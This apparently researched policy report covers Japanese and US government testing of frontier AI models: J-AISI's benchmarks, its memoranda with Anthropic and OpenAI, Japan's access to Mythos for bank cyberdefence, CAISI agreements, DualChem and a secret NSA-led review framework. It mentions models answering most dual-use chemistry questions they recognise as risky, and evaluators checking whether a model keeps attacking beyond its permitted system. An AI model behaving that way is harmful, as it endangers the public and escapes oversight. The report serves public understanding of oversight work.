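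J-AISI also led the launch in October 2025 of a project to develop a benchmark, a common set of tests for comparing AI systems. Subcommittees looked at how people use AI, what kinds of content to test and which countermeasures to consider. They spent the rest of the fiscal year designing the tests and preparing sample data. By May 2026 the project was called JAI-Trust. J-AISI has described this preparatory work but does not appear to have published a ranking of models from it.

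Murakami sees the benchmark as the foundation for J-AISI's own testing. She contrasts the Japanese approach with that of Britain and the United States, whose governments built their own ability to test models. In Japan, companies and public bodies would create the benchmark together, and the government would use it to evaluate systems and inform policy. Companies are more likely to use a test they helped write, but they also know what is in it and may prefer questions their products already handle well.

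J-AISI's security meetings are less formal. It held four between February 2025 and January 2026 with experts from industry, government and universities. Eleven IT industry associations joined from the second meeting onwards. They discussed how to protect AI systems from attack and how to find weaknesses in public services and other social systems that use AI. J-AISI reports that the associations made the discussions broader and more active, but it does not mention any joint decision. In January 2026, it also invited Japanese security companies to a red-teaming competition in Singapore, where they could practise attacks.

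### Who has tested Japanese models

J-AISI's September 2025 overview of its partners' work included ratings of Japanese models that NII had published. NII put 183 questions from AnswerCarefully to models that can answer in Japanese and used an automated judge to rate the answers acceptable or unacceptable. The Japanese models included some from CyberAgent, Stockmark, rinna and Preferred Networks. LLM-jp, from a research project that NII leads, did best among the Japanese models. Alibaba's Qwen2 and Microsoft's Phi-3 also did well.

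There are reasons to treat these ratings with some caution. The label on LLM-jp's result suggests that its developers trained it on AnswerCarefully data, which would have given it an advantage on similar questions. NII warned that the automated evaluation was imperfect. In another experiment, three experienced people rated each answer from 12 systems so that NII could compare human and automated ratings. The rated models are now old, so the results are a poor guide to the systems that Japanese companies currently sell.

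There seems to be no public record of J-AISI itself testing a model from SB Intuitions, NTT, Preferred Networks or any other Japanese company, or of any of them giving it a model before release. The companies may have shared some results privately, and J-AISI has taken part in joint tests with foreign institutes. But J-AISI's March 2026 annual report still treats third-party evaluation as a capability it has to build. The report also notes that the British and American institutes already evaluate models with companies and that Japan "needs to explore" similar cooperation.

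One of J-AISI's partners may start regular testing sooner. On 14 October 2026, NICT, Preferred Networks and the cloud company Sakura Internet announced a platform that would continuously check generative AI with borderline questions, according to Nihon Jiji Shimbun. They hope to launch it in the next fiscal year. Developers can train their models on a fixed set of questions, and continuous testing could help with this problem. However, Preferred Networks develops models itself, so the results would be more convincing if someone without a product to sell checked them.

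### J-AISI's limits and its growth in 2026

J-AISI is fairly open about its weaknesses, including its difficulty in hiring specialists on civil-service terms. It also calls itself a "virtual organization" because its work depends on many bodies with their own rules and systems for handling information. If a company gave J-AISI confidential test results, officials might have to work out which partners could see them before anyone could analyse them. That would add to the delays from its layered supervision, and delays are a serious problem when developers release new models every few months.

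The Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, one of the two bodies that oversee IPA, was blunter in *Promoting a Fundamental Strengthening of the AI Safety Institute* (2026), which blamed J-AISI's weak staffing and budget for its inadequate work on safety and security. The ministry was partly arguing for more money, but its explanation fits J-AISI's own account.

The ruling Liberal Democratic Party had proposed remedies on 19 December 2025. It wanted every ministry to send staff to J-AISI, and J-AISI to be free to pay specialists more than civil servants. The Cabinet Office would become a joint supervisor and help provide stable funding, according to its *Response to the Proposals of the LDP's AI and Web3 Subcommittee*. Higher pay would directly address the shortage of specialists. Staff on loan from ministries would help J-AISI grow faster, but they might arrive knowing little about testing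 models and leave once they had learned. A second supervisor could bring more money, but might also add to the layers that already slow J-AISI down.

J-AISI had not doubled its staff by 21 May 2026, when Murakami's slides still listed the increase as a plan. It was then reviewing its mission. It wanted to create measures of AI safety, test systems itself, collect and share information, and work with other countries. It also planned to give technical support to inquiries under Article 16 of the AI Act, including those into deepfakes and copyright infringement. Thirty people attended its first technical workshop with South Korea's institute in October, Nihon Jiji Shimbun reported.

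The party's AI and web3 subcommittee also wants developers around the world to have J-AISI evaluate their frontier models before they announce or release them. J-AISI would at first rely on help from other public bodies and private companies, and later do the work itself. The subcommittee also called for cooperation agreements with the world's leading developers, about two months after J-AISI had signed one with Anthropic.

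## Japan's dealings with Anthropic and OpenAI

J-AISI signed a memorandum of cooperation with Anthropic on 29 October 2025 and one with OpenAI on 29 May 2026. Both concern methods of evaluating AI, and J-AISI does not seem to have received an unreleased model to test under either. In June 2026, Japan's government and some Japanese banks got access to Claude Mythos, Anthropic's model with strong hacking abilities, through talks between the Japanese and American finance ministries. They wanted to use it to find weaknesses in their own systems.

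### The two memoranda

The memorandum with Anthropic aims to advance the science of AI evaluation. *Signing of an MOC with Anthropic* (2025), a short summary in Japanese and English from the Japan AI Safety Institute, describes an agreement to share knowledge and good practice on how companies can evaluate the capabilities, limits and risks of AI models. The two sides also plan to keep discussing trends in AI and to support work on tools and benchmarks that other countries could use.

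The word "companies" suggests that J-AISI and Anthropic might discuss how often a company should repeat a test question, or how it should check an automated judge's verdicts. The summary does not provide for J-AISI to test Anthropic's models itself.

The memorandum with OpenAI covers more subjects but commits the parties to less. According to the Japan AI Safety Institute's *Signing of an MOC with OpenAI* (2026), the memorandum aims to "explore opportunities for cooperation" on safety evaluation, benchmarking and cybersecurity. The institute and OpenAI agreed to exchange views on safety in particular industries, share insights on evaluation methods and keep up a dialogue. The Japanese version of the summary is weaker still, since its literal wording is that the two sides agree to exchange views about sharing such insights.

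| | Anthropic, October 2025 | OpenAI, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Advance the science of AI evaluation | Explore opportunities for cooperation |
| Subjects | How companies evaluate models; trends in AI | Safety evaluation, benchmarking, cybersecurity, safety in particular industries |
| What the parties agreed to do | Exchange information and best practices; keep exchanging views | Exchange views, share insights, keep up a dialogue |
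| Access to unreleased models | Not mentioned in the summary | Not mentioned in the summary |
| Confidentiality, duration and legal effect | Not published | Not published |

J-AISI could point to the promise to exchange information if it asked Anthropic how the company tests a model for hacking skills, while OpenAI could keep its promise to explore opportunities just by attending a meeting. In practice the difference may be small, because both companies can probably decline any particular request. Memoranda of cooperation are usually unenforceable statements of intent, and nothing in the summaries suggests that these two are exceptions.

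J-AISI does not appear to have published the full text of either memorandum, so a confidential clause on access to unreleased models is possible. But J-AISI would have had good reason to announce one, because since December 2025 the ruling party has wanted it to test frontier models before release. In its proposal that month, which appears in J-AISI slides, the party also asked J-AISI to get better at evaluating cybersecurity so that Japan could respond to attacks by AI. That may explain why cybersecurity is in the OpenAI memorandum but not in the summary of the earlier one with Anthropic.

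Anthropic's account of its memorandum matches J-AISI's. When it announced its new Tokyo office, Anthropic described the memorandum as a way to work together on evaluation methods and monitor trends. It also mentioned its formal agreements with CAISI and its continuing work with UK AISI, and gave the two institutes' joint evaluation of its model Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024 as an example. It gave no example of a test it planned to do with J-AISI.

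Anthropic's arrangement with J-AISI is probably more limited than its 2026 agreement with Australia's institute, under which it agreed to share findings about its models' risks and take part in joint evaluations. GovTech Review's *Federal government and Anthropic sign MOU for AI safety research* (2026) says the Australian agreement mirrors Anthropic's arrangements with the American, British and Japanese institutes, but neither J-AISI nor Anthropic mentioned joint evaluations when they signed theirs.

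### What has come of them

Neither memorandum has produced much that is publicly visible. Five months after signing with Anthropic, the Japan AI Safety Institute (J-AISI) recorded the signing in its annual report but listed no joint test, tool or paper. The report mentions exchanges of opinion with unnamed overseas AI companies, which may well have included Anthropic. It also says Japan still needs to explore testing models with companies, which suggests that the Anthropic memorandum did not already provide for this.

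OpenAI's memorandum has had less time to produce results. In August 2026, the signing was still the latest entry in *Activities (International)*, a list on the Japan AI Safety Institute's website. In the institute's July overview of its work, the section on international collaboration covers only the International Network and mentions neither company.

These gaps are only weak evidence that nothing happened. J-AISI may have held useful meetings without announcing them, and an exchange of views produces little to publish. But the public record does not show whether either company has told J-AISI anything it would not tell a customer.

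### Japan asks for Mythos

Anthropic unveiled Mythos in April 2026 and at first let only about 50 companies and organisations use it, including large American technology firms. Japan's three largest banks, the "megabanks" MUFG Bank, Sumitomo Mitsui Banking Corporation and Mizuho Bank, were not yet among them. They had reason to worry, because a criminal with a similar model could look for flaws in the software that moves their customers' money.

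Satsuki Katayama, the minister for finance and financial services, acted first. On 22 April she confirmed that she would meet the Bank of Japan, the megabanks and the Tokyo Stock Exchange that Friday. The Financial Services Agency (FSA), which supervises banks, had approached them. According to the FSA's *Press Conference by KATAYAMA Satsuki, Minister of Finance* (2026), she said that the participants would compare what they knew and that she did not expect firm conclusions.

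The Japanese government then asked the United States to let the three banks use the model. On 12 May, officials of the banks met Scott Bessent, the American Treasury Secretary, who was visiting Japan. Jiji Press reported in *Japan Megabanks Seek Access to Mythos AI Model* that his side indicated it would look favourably on giving the banks access. By the end of his visit on 13 May, Bessent had told Katayama that the government and financial institutions would have access within two weeks.

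On 14 May, a working group of officials, the megabanks and other organisations met to discuss the threat. The next day Michael Sellitto, Anthropic's head of global affairs, met Masaaki Taira, who leads the ruling Liberal Democratic Party's work on cybersecurity. Sellitto said Anthropic hoped to cooperate fully with Japan's measures against cyberattacks, according to Jiji Press's *Anthropic Executive Vows to Cooperate with Japan on Mythos*. Taira gave the only account of the conversation, and it includes no promise of access and no date.

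Katayama made Bessent's assurance public on 22 May and said Japan would get Mythos later that month. On the same day, the FSA urged financial institutions to take short-term countermeasures, including being ready to suspend their systems, according to The Straits Times' *Japan government to get access to Anthropic's latest AI*. A bank might, for example, suspend online transfers for a few hours to repair a serious flaw.

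The FSA's advice was useful whether or not the Americans kept their promise. Attackers could attack Japanese banks before the banks got Mythos, and a bank can plan an emergency shutdown without it.

### OpenAI's model arrives first

OpenAI gave Japanese banks a model of this kind a few days before Anthropic did. Katayama met OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, on 29 May and told reporters that certain financial institutions now had access to GPT-5.5-Cyber. OpenAI had coordinated the access with the American government. "Until now, we had not had access to frontier AI," she said, according to the Financial Services Agency.

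Katayama's remark is good evidence that the Anthropic memorandum, then seven months old, had not given the Japanese government access to a model she regarded as frontier AI. She was speaking mainly about banks and may not have known about a confidential test at J-AISI, but she was working closely with the cybersecurity minister and would probably have heard of one.

Katayama also said that OpenAI would provide the model "as set out in a memorandum", but she did not say which one. J-AISI signed its memorandum with OpenAI the same day. If she meant that one, its published summary omits a very important term. A separate document seems somewhat more likely, because the summary mentions neither banks nor a model, and the institutions in question were already OpenAI's customers.

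Mythos took longer, and Katayama did not know why. She thought the US government might still be considering how to handle an executive order, and she mentioned the model's relationship with the Department of War as another possible reason. She said OpenAI was not subject to such constraints.

### Who received Mythos

Japan got access to Claude Mythos Preview on 2 June, about a week later than Bessent had promised. Anthropic opened the model that day to about 150 more companies and organisations in over 15 countries, Jiji Press reported in *Japanese Govt, Banks among 150 Entities Newly Given Mythos Access*. Katayama said these included the Government of Japan and some Japanese financial institutions, and that the two finance ministries had agreed on this beforehand.

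Katayama declined to say which institutions or how many, because the contracts were between private companies. A source told the news agency Kyodo that MUFG Bank and other leading banks would probably be among them, according to Japan Today's *Gov't, banks given access to latest Anthropic AI model for security*. She also did not say which parts of the government could use Mythos. The Japanese government did not pay for the banks' access.

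Users had to meet Anthropic's own security requirements, according to a longer Russian version of the Jiji report, *Japanese Government and Banks Gain Access to Anthropic's AI Model Mythos* (2026). The company said the wider group would include organisations in electricity, water, communications and healthcare. Japanese ministers had asked for important sectors besides finance to be included, but Katayama left the details to Hisashi Matsumoto, the cybersecurity minister. On 3 June, Matsumoto welcomed the access given to the government and financial institutions but did not announce any for other sectors.

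According to the Financial Services Agency, Katayama said on 2 June that starting work would be "a separate matter" from getting access. She thought only companies like Microsoft or Apple could do all the testing themselves. Japanese banks did not write all of their own software, so the outside firms that built their systems would have to help.

She hoped this would spread the benefits. A firm that repairs a flaw for one bank can look for the same flaw at its other customers, and the working group could pass on what its members learned. Industries without close ties to these software firms would presumably benefit less. Katayama called the working group a Japanese version of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for selected users of Mythos.

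There is no public sign that J-AISI helped to obtain Mythos, used the model or received the banks' results. Katayama did not mention the institute at her press conferences on 22 April, 29 May, 2 June or 24 June. She did mention the National Cybersecurity Office, which is one of the bodies that oversee J-AISI, so information could have reached the institute through that office.

### The access did not last

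By 24 June, Japan's access to Mythos was on hold. Katayama said it would probably resume soon, because Bessent had told her the service would come back shortly.

She did not explain the interruption, but the likely cause was a US order of 12 June that barred foreign nationals from two newer Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, as iNews24 reported. The order does not seem to have named Mythos Preview, the version Japan had. If it was the cause, the Japanese users had Mythos for only ten days, too little time to search many banking systems, especially if they first had to bring in outside firms.

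On 27 June, the American government let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to "trusted" American organisations, according to The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to 'trusted' US organizations* (2026). It is unclear whether or when the Japanese users got Mythos back. In August, *Banks in Japan Turn to AI for Cyberdefense* (Amari, 2026) reported that Japanese banks were working with Google and Anthropic on cyberdefence. This shows that the relationship with Anthropic continued, but the banks could have been using another of its models.

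The banks at least had alternatives. They already had OpenAI's model, and on 24 June Google offered the megabanks CodeMender, a tool that finds flaws in software, writes repairs and automates applying them. Katayama liked that Google has data centres in Japan, because the banks would not have to send their source code abroad. According to the Financial Services Agency, she said Google's terms also ruled out storing customers' data or training on it.

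With three suppliers, the banks could compare products and would suffer less if one became unavailable. But all three are American, so a broader US restriction could affect them all at once.

### Access for defence and access for evaluation

Japan asked for access to Mythos so that it could defend itself. A bank with access for defence uses the model to find and repair flaws in its own software, while an institute with access for evaluation studies the model itself. Both might call their work "testing", as Katayama did on 2 June, but the bank is testing its own systems, not the model.

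Suppose a bank asks Mythos to search its transfer software and the model finds 12 flaws. The bank can repair all 12, which makes its customers safer. But it does not know how many flaws the software had, so it cannot tell how many the model missed. An evaluator would use software with, say, 20 known flaws and count how many the model found. The evaluator could then check whether the model can exploit them, and run the same test on other models for comparison.

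An evaluator would also ask whether the model would help somebody who was clearly planning a robbery, and whether it would carry on attacking after it had left the system it was supposed to test. A bank has no reason to ask either question. The evaluator might also need a version with reduced safeguards, while a bank only needs a model that is good at finding flaws.

Banks and evaluators also share their results with different people. A bank has to keep an unrepaired flaw secret because disclosing it would help attackers. Its contract might also restrict what it can tell the government about the model. An evaluator can tell ministers how dangerous a model is without revealing any bank's weaknesses, and ministers can use that information when deciding what to ask of the developer.

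The two kinds of access overlap a little. After a few weeks of searching its own code, a bank would have a rough idea of how good the model was. Officials with access for defence could also run some proper tests if the terms allowed it and they had the staff. But the bank would learn almost nothing about whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon.

Japan has depended on other countries' evaluations of AI models. In May, when a reporter asked whether GPT-5.5 was as significant as Mythos, Minister Katayama cited UK AISI, which she said had found that GPT-5.5 exceeded a certain threshold. Japanese banks were about to use the model on their own systems at the time. Under the revised Basic Plan of July 2026, J-AISI is supposed to test models' cybersecurity capabilities itself.

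### Whether the memoranda helped

Japan got access to Anthropic's Mythos model through its finance ministry and the US Treasury. Finance Minister Katayama raised the matter with Treasury Secretary Bessent, who gave his assurance, and Japanese finance officials then worked out the details with their American counterparts. On 2 June, Katayama thanked the American officials involved and described the work of her ministry and the FSA. She did not mention the memorandum that J-AISI had signed with Anthropic.

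Anthropic still had to provide the service and sign contracts with the banks. But Katayama described Anthropic as a private company "at least in principle" and said the American government was "taking a leading role". She thought Washington had to settle difficult questions about defence and classified information before Japan could have access. J-AISI could not have settled those questions with Anthropic, however good their relationship was.

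Supporters could reply that the memoranda mainly create contacts, which become valuable when something goes wrong. An official who already knows the right person at a company can get an answer in hours instead of weeks. A company that has worked with a government may also be more willing to recommend that government as a safe partner.

Some evidence supports this. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, came to Tokyo to sign the memorandum the week the company opened its office there. He also met Prime Minister Takaichi and addressed a digital policy committee of the Liberal Democratic Party. Less than seven months later, another Anthropic executive, in Tokyo, offered help to a senior member of that party. OpenAI's signing with J-AISI also coincided with Kwon's meeting with Katayama, so the company may have planned the two together.

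Anthropic was opening an office and looking for customers in Japan anyway, so its executives would probably have met ministers and party leaders without a memorandum. Sellitto made his offer three days after the megabanks met Bessent, and it does not appear to have changed the timetable. Anthropic also admitted organisations from more than 15 countries at once. Good relations may have helped Japan get onto the list, but the general expansion and Bessent's promise explain most of what happened.

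An exchange on 29 May is stronger evidence against the reply. A reporter asked Katayama about Anthropic's announcement that it would make technology comparable to Mythos generally available. She said the government had received no notification. Her officials had asked OpenAI about the reports, and she intended to check with Anthropic's representatives in Japan and with the American government. J-AISI and Anthropic discuss future developments in AI under a memorandum, which should have been a good way to hear such news early. J-AISI may have known and not told her, but in that case the contact did little to help the minister who was trying to protect the banks.

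The benefits of better contacts might take longer to appear. Anthropic's and OpenAI's Japanese arms gave their views to the working group on the AI Act in November 2026, and Anthropic accepted the idea of legal duties. It is hard to say whether J-AISI's memoranda contributed to their participation, since Google also took part and J-AISI has not announced a memorandum with Google.

### No known pre-release testing by J-AISI

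There is no public record of J-AISI having had pre-release access to any frontier model by late 2026. The Japanese government's access to Mythos Preview does not count, because Anthropic had already given the model to selected users two months earlier, though not to the public, and Japan wanted it for defence. A secret evaluation is possible, though J-AISI has announced much smaller achievements, such as guides, workshops and a red-teaming competition.

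J-AISI may not have been ready to make good use of such access. In March 2026 it was still planning an environment for evaluating AI independently, and it hoped to then study how people might misuse frontier models. A developer a few weeks from a release would want testers who could start at once and tell it something new.

UK AISI, by contrast, gets models before deployment under voluntary agreements with the main developers. In October 2026 it was evaluating the newest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. But UK AISI reported in September that no organisation outside the United States, including itself, had Mythos 5.1, a later version of Mythos. If the American government objected to J-AISI having access to such a model, the developer's consent would not be enough.

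## Voluntary testing agreements in the United States

The US government has arranged to test some American developers' frontier models before release. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) signed its first agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. On 5 May 2026 its AI centre, then called CAISI, announced others with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The companies take part voluntarily and decide when to release their models. Since June 2026 the government has also been building a separate system for models with strong hacking abilities. The National Security Agency (NSA), the country's electronic intelligence agency, has the leading role in that system.

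### The terms made public

The first agreements gave NIST access to each company's "major new models" before and after their release, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). At that time, President Biden's 2023 executive order also required companies to share safety data on advanced systems. President Trump repealed the order within hours of taking office in January 2025. The agreements remained in effect, but NIST now depended much more on the companies' consent.

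In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He told it to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025). He also told it to investigate foreign influence through adversaries' AI systems and to oppose foreign rules that would burden American technology. CAISI later renegotiated its earlier agreements to match these instructions and the president's AI Action Plan. It does not appear to have published either version, so it is hard to tell which terms changed.

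The May 2026 agreements let CAISI test a model before and after public release, according to the summary in its announcement. Testing after release matters because a company may later change the model's filters, and users often find weaknesses that testers missed.

Developers "frequently", but apparently not always, supply models with reduced or removed safeguards. CAISI did not explain who decides whether to do so.

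The agreements also allow testing in classified settings. For example, government chemists might know from secret files at which step most attempts to make a nerve agent fail. They would want to ask the model about that step, but the question would reveal the secret to anyone who read it. On a classified system, they can ask without showing the question to the company's staff.

Specialists from other parts of government may join the evaluations. They regularly give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, an interagency group of experts that CAISI convenes to work on AI and national security. CAISI did not say how much of this feedback reaches the developer. Since one aim of the agreements is "voluntary product improvements", CAISI presumably passes on at least the problems it wants fixed.

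CAISI also uses the agreements, under which companies submit models for safety tests, to learn how American AI compares with that of other countries.

### What the public cannot see

By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some on unreleased advanced models. If it started counting in August 2024, it averaged about two a month. The total seems to include post-release tests and other research, so it does not show how often CAISI tested models before release.

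CAISI did not list the 40 evaluations or say how long each took, what it found or whether a company changed anything as a result. An evaluation could be anything from an afternoon of automated questions to a month of work by a large team. The Congressional Research Service notes that the first agreements did not provide for public transparency about testing or include every frontier company.

CAISI has been more open about some Chinese models. It published assessments of DeepSeek V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 but revealed little about how it evaluates language models, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*. Anyone can download the two models, so CAISI did not need their developers' permission to test them. It has to be more careful with an American company's unreleased model, because a company whose secrets appeared in a public report might not submit its next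 one.

This explains why CAISI would keep some details confidential, but not the June 2026 order to stop publishing assessments altogether. By August, members of Congress were asking why the reports had stopped.

### DualChem, a chemistry test built with Scale AI

One public product of CAISI's work with companies is DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that the centre developed with Scale AI, which builds AI tests for governments and businesses. They announced their partnership in February 2025 under a research and development agreement, which lets a public body and a company do research together. Scale published DualChem in autumn 2026, after CAISI became CAISSI.

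Scale asked the centre which area of national security to begin with, and the government chose chemistry. Experts selected questions on subjects such as designing molecules, making substances and managing information, and evaluators with doctoral-level knowledge reviewed them. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, earlier tests had concentrated on openly harmful requests. The questions in DualChem are dual-use, meaning that people could ask them for legitimate or harmful purposes. For example, a user might ask how to synthesise a protein, a process that can produce useful or harmful materials.

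Scale tested about 30 frontier models on the 600 questions. The models were generally about 50% accurate, and the best reached roughly 67%. The models' judgements of how dangerous a question was also differed significantly from the experts'.

The most worrying result was that models answered most of the questions they identified as potentially dual-use. Madhu Sehwag, who led the research at Scale, had expected models to refuse high-risk, low-benefit questions more often than low-risk, high-benefit ones, but the researchers did not find this pattern. A developer could use the finding to retrain its model, since the main problem seems to be that identifying a risk has little effect on how a model responds.

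The accuracy scores are harder to interpret. Sehwag's team wanted to know the "uplift" for a beginner, meaning how much more the person could do with a model's help than without it. Scores on written questions are not enough to measure this, because a beginner also needs equipment, ingredients and practical skill, and may not be able to tell which half of a model's answers is correct. To measure uplift properly, researchers would need to compare people who use a model with people who use only textbooks and a search engine.

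Scale has kept the test data private so that developers cannot train their models on it. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, said that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests, meaning they learn the answers without getting better at the subject. But keeping the data private also prevents outsiders from checking whether the questions are any good.

Scale also has a commercial interest in the results, though this doesn't make them wrong. Fenkell said the company could "easily" build similar tests in any other field the government cared about.

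### The executive order of June 2026

The CAISI agreements cover several kinds of risk, but the government wanted a special procedure for models that are good at hacking. Trump cancelled the first signing of an order on the subject because he did not want to slow innovation. On 2 June 2026, he signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). The order gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework with developers.

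The procedure starts with a classified benchmark that measures a model's cyber capabilities. After consulting other officials, the NSA's director decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building meets that standard. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government choose those partners together.

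The 30-day period ends when the model is released to partners, which may be well before the public launch, though many news reports shortened this to 30 days before release. Suppose a company plans to give a new model to some banks and power companies on 1 October and to everybody else in November. The government could have it from 1 September, and the banks could use it to repair their systems throughout October. Thirty days is the maximum, so a company that offered three days would also be within the terms of the order.

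The order states that it does not authorise any mandatory licence or permit for new models. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), a client guide from the law firm Ropes & Gray, describes the order as voluntary in form but as creating significant institutions, including secret NSA benchmarks and a government-managed review period. The guide also calls the order the administration's first direct involvement in testing models before deployment, which overlooks the agreements CAISI had announced four weeks earlier.

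| | CAISI agreements | Framework under Order 14409 |
|---|---|---|
| Main testing body | CAISI, with specialists from other agencies | The NSA sets the threshold and decides which models meet it |
| Risks | National security risks, including cyber, biological and chemical ones | Cyber capabilities |
| Timing | Before and after public release | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners |
| Can a developer decline? | Yes | Yes |
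| What is public | A summary of the terms | The order, but not the framework |

The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency are jointly designing the framework. They must consult NIST, but the order does not name CAISI. CAISI does have some part in the framework, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. Still, the arrangement is hard to reconcile with Lutnick's promise that CAISI would be the industry's main contact in government.

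The Congressional Research Service warned that major developers might decline to take part, that the definition of a covered model might be too narrow, or that 30 days might be too short to find the risks. The order also came with no new money. Another concern is that government computers would attract hackers because they would hold sensitive details about many powerful models and about flaws in software.

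### A finished framework that remains secret

The White House met its deadline. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported that an official confirmed on 3 August that the framework was final and that industry representatives would discuss it at the White House the next day. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reported that the White House did not disclose which tests it would use or when companies would begin using the framework. The White House also would not say who had seen the document.

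The tests measure whether advanced American models can carry out cyberattacks, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). People familiar with the plan told Politico that it would apply only to American developers' top products and exempt cheaper ones. If they are right, the framework would not cover a Chinese model that anyone can download, however good it was at hacking. It would probably also not cover a model that was excellent at biology but poor at hacking, though CAISI could still test that model under an agreement.

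The White House does not appear to have published the framework. In August it had no plan to release the details, and in September CBS News reported that the framework was still secret. On 9 October the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) still found no public definition of a covered frontier model and no public criteria for choosing trusted partners.

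Neither the government nor a company has to publish the result of a review or reveal that one took place. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, voluntarily disclosed that the company had submitted its Astra model and said the process was "productive". His statement is good evidence that at least one leading developer uses the framework, but it does not show what the testers found.

Semafor's *View*, an opinion column, gives arguments for and against keeping the government's AI reviews secret. The argument against is that governments do not keep their methods for approving medicines or their car safety tests secret, and that secrecy makes the results of AI reviews hard to trust. But the columnist also thinks the government's knowledge of AI safety is still limited and that the reviews mainly give it early warning of what companies are building. The government may want to use that information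 in its own cyber operations, which would be a reason for secrecy.

The case for secrecy is strong for test questions and unrepaired weaknesses but much weaker for the rules of the process. The White House could, without helping hackers, publish how long a review usually lasts, who receives the results and how a company can dispute a finding.

Secrecy may also favour large companies. The White House said it had discussed the framework with OpenAI and Anthropic, but open-source developers, who publish their models for others to use and change, were mostly absent from the preview. According to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026), a coalition of left- and right-wing groups wants the framework published. A small developer that has never seen the rules cannot plan a release around them. This is a particular problem for open models, because developers cannot recall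 downloaded copies if officials later find a danger.

The Federation of American Scientists objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. The federation proposes that publicly funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory assess the standards. These centres have secure buildings and take no money from the developers whose models they would assess. NIST would publish the criteria for trusted partners, and government agencies would still make the final decisions. An extra assessor would take time and money, but the proposal would provide some independent checking without making the tests public.

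It is also debatable how voluntary the framework is. *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) listed this as an open question in July. A few weeks earlier, the government had blocked Anthropic's most advanced models for nearly three weeks over national security concerns. The order gives officials no power to do this, but other laws do. After that episode, a developer may think it wise to let the government review its model when invited.

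On 29 September Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary promise of internal controls, internal monitoring teams, outside audits and board oversight. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes that the president called this "self-policing". Officials met the signatories on 3 December and set dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic are to hire outside auditors by the end of 2026. By 31 January 2027, each company is to have minimum internal standards and will aim to have an independent board committee review its compliance. The dates make the accord easier to monitor, but each company will hire its own auditor.

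### Changes of director, name and reporting line

Both of CAISI's directors in 2026 left the post. Collin Burns took over in April and left in less than a week. The White House removed him after realising that he had worked for Anthropic, according to a Washington Post report cited in MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. Anthropic was in a dispute with the administration at the time.

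A week after that report, Chris Fall, who had held senior posts at the Department of Energy in Trump's first term, became director. He resigned in July after about three months, and the administration did not explain why. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, has since also served as the centre's acting director. There has been no sign of a permanent appointment.

Burns's removal shows one reason such a centre is hard to staff. Many of the people who know how to test frontier models learned to do it at the companies that build them. Past work for Anthropic is a fair reason to keep someone away from decisions about Anthropic's models. But if it disqualifies them altogether, the centre, which already pays less than the companies do, will have far fewer experts to choose from.

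The centre first changed its name in June 2025, dropping the word "safety". FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* reported that its work would stay largely the same. The second change followed Trump's order of 29 September 2026 telling government departments to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Within two weeks, news reports were calling the centre CAISSI. Neither renaming seems to have ended any testing agreement, but the new names make the centre's history harder to follow, particularly for foreign partners whose documents use an older name.

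The changes in who supervises the centre are more important. In about April, Lutnick invited two White House officials, Michael Kratsios, who directs the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, to help manage it, according to a report by the news site The Information that CNA summarised on 12 October. The administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House to report to them. A White House official attributed the plan to poor coordination with the Commerce Department and wanted the centre's leaders closer to the people who make decisions about AI.

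This plan is consistent with the informal reporting to a White House office that the Associated Press described on 8 November, but it is unclear whether the three officials have moved. The two sources asked for anonymity, and the White House did not answer the news agency's specific questions about the centre.

The critics mainly fear that the White House could alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. If testers found that a popular American model could help someone make a biological weapon, the White House might worry about the effect on the company and on competition with China. An official who reported informally to the White House might tone down the finding without being asked. Amos Toh, of the Brennan Center for Justice, also worries that treating AI safety as a matter of national security hides decisions from the public and draws attention away from privacy, consumer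 protection and civil rights.

The more hopeful view is that the centre will gain prominence and money. This is plausible, because findings are of little use if nobody with power reads them. The White House left the centre out of Gold Eagle, a programme launched in July to coordinate reports of software flaws across the government. Leaving it out would be harder if its officials worked beside the president's advisers.

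No one has publicly identified a finding that the White House changed, but outsiders would have little chance of noticing one because the centre has stopped publishing its assessments. The removal of Burns is better evidence for the critics, because it shows the White House was willing to intervene in the centre's staffing over a link to a company it was arguing with. The case for more influence and money is still based mostly on hope. The centre could answer much of the criticism by publishing its findings again, even in shortened form.

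### Why companies sign and what they keep

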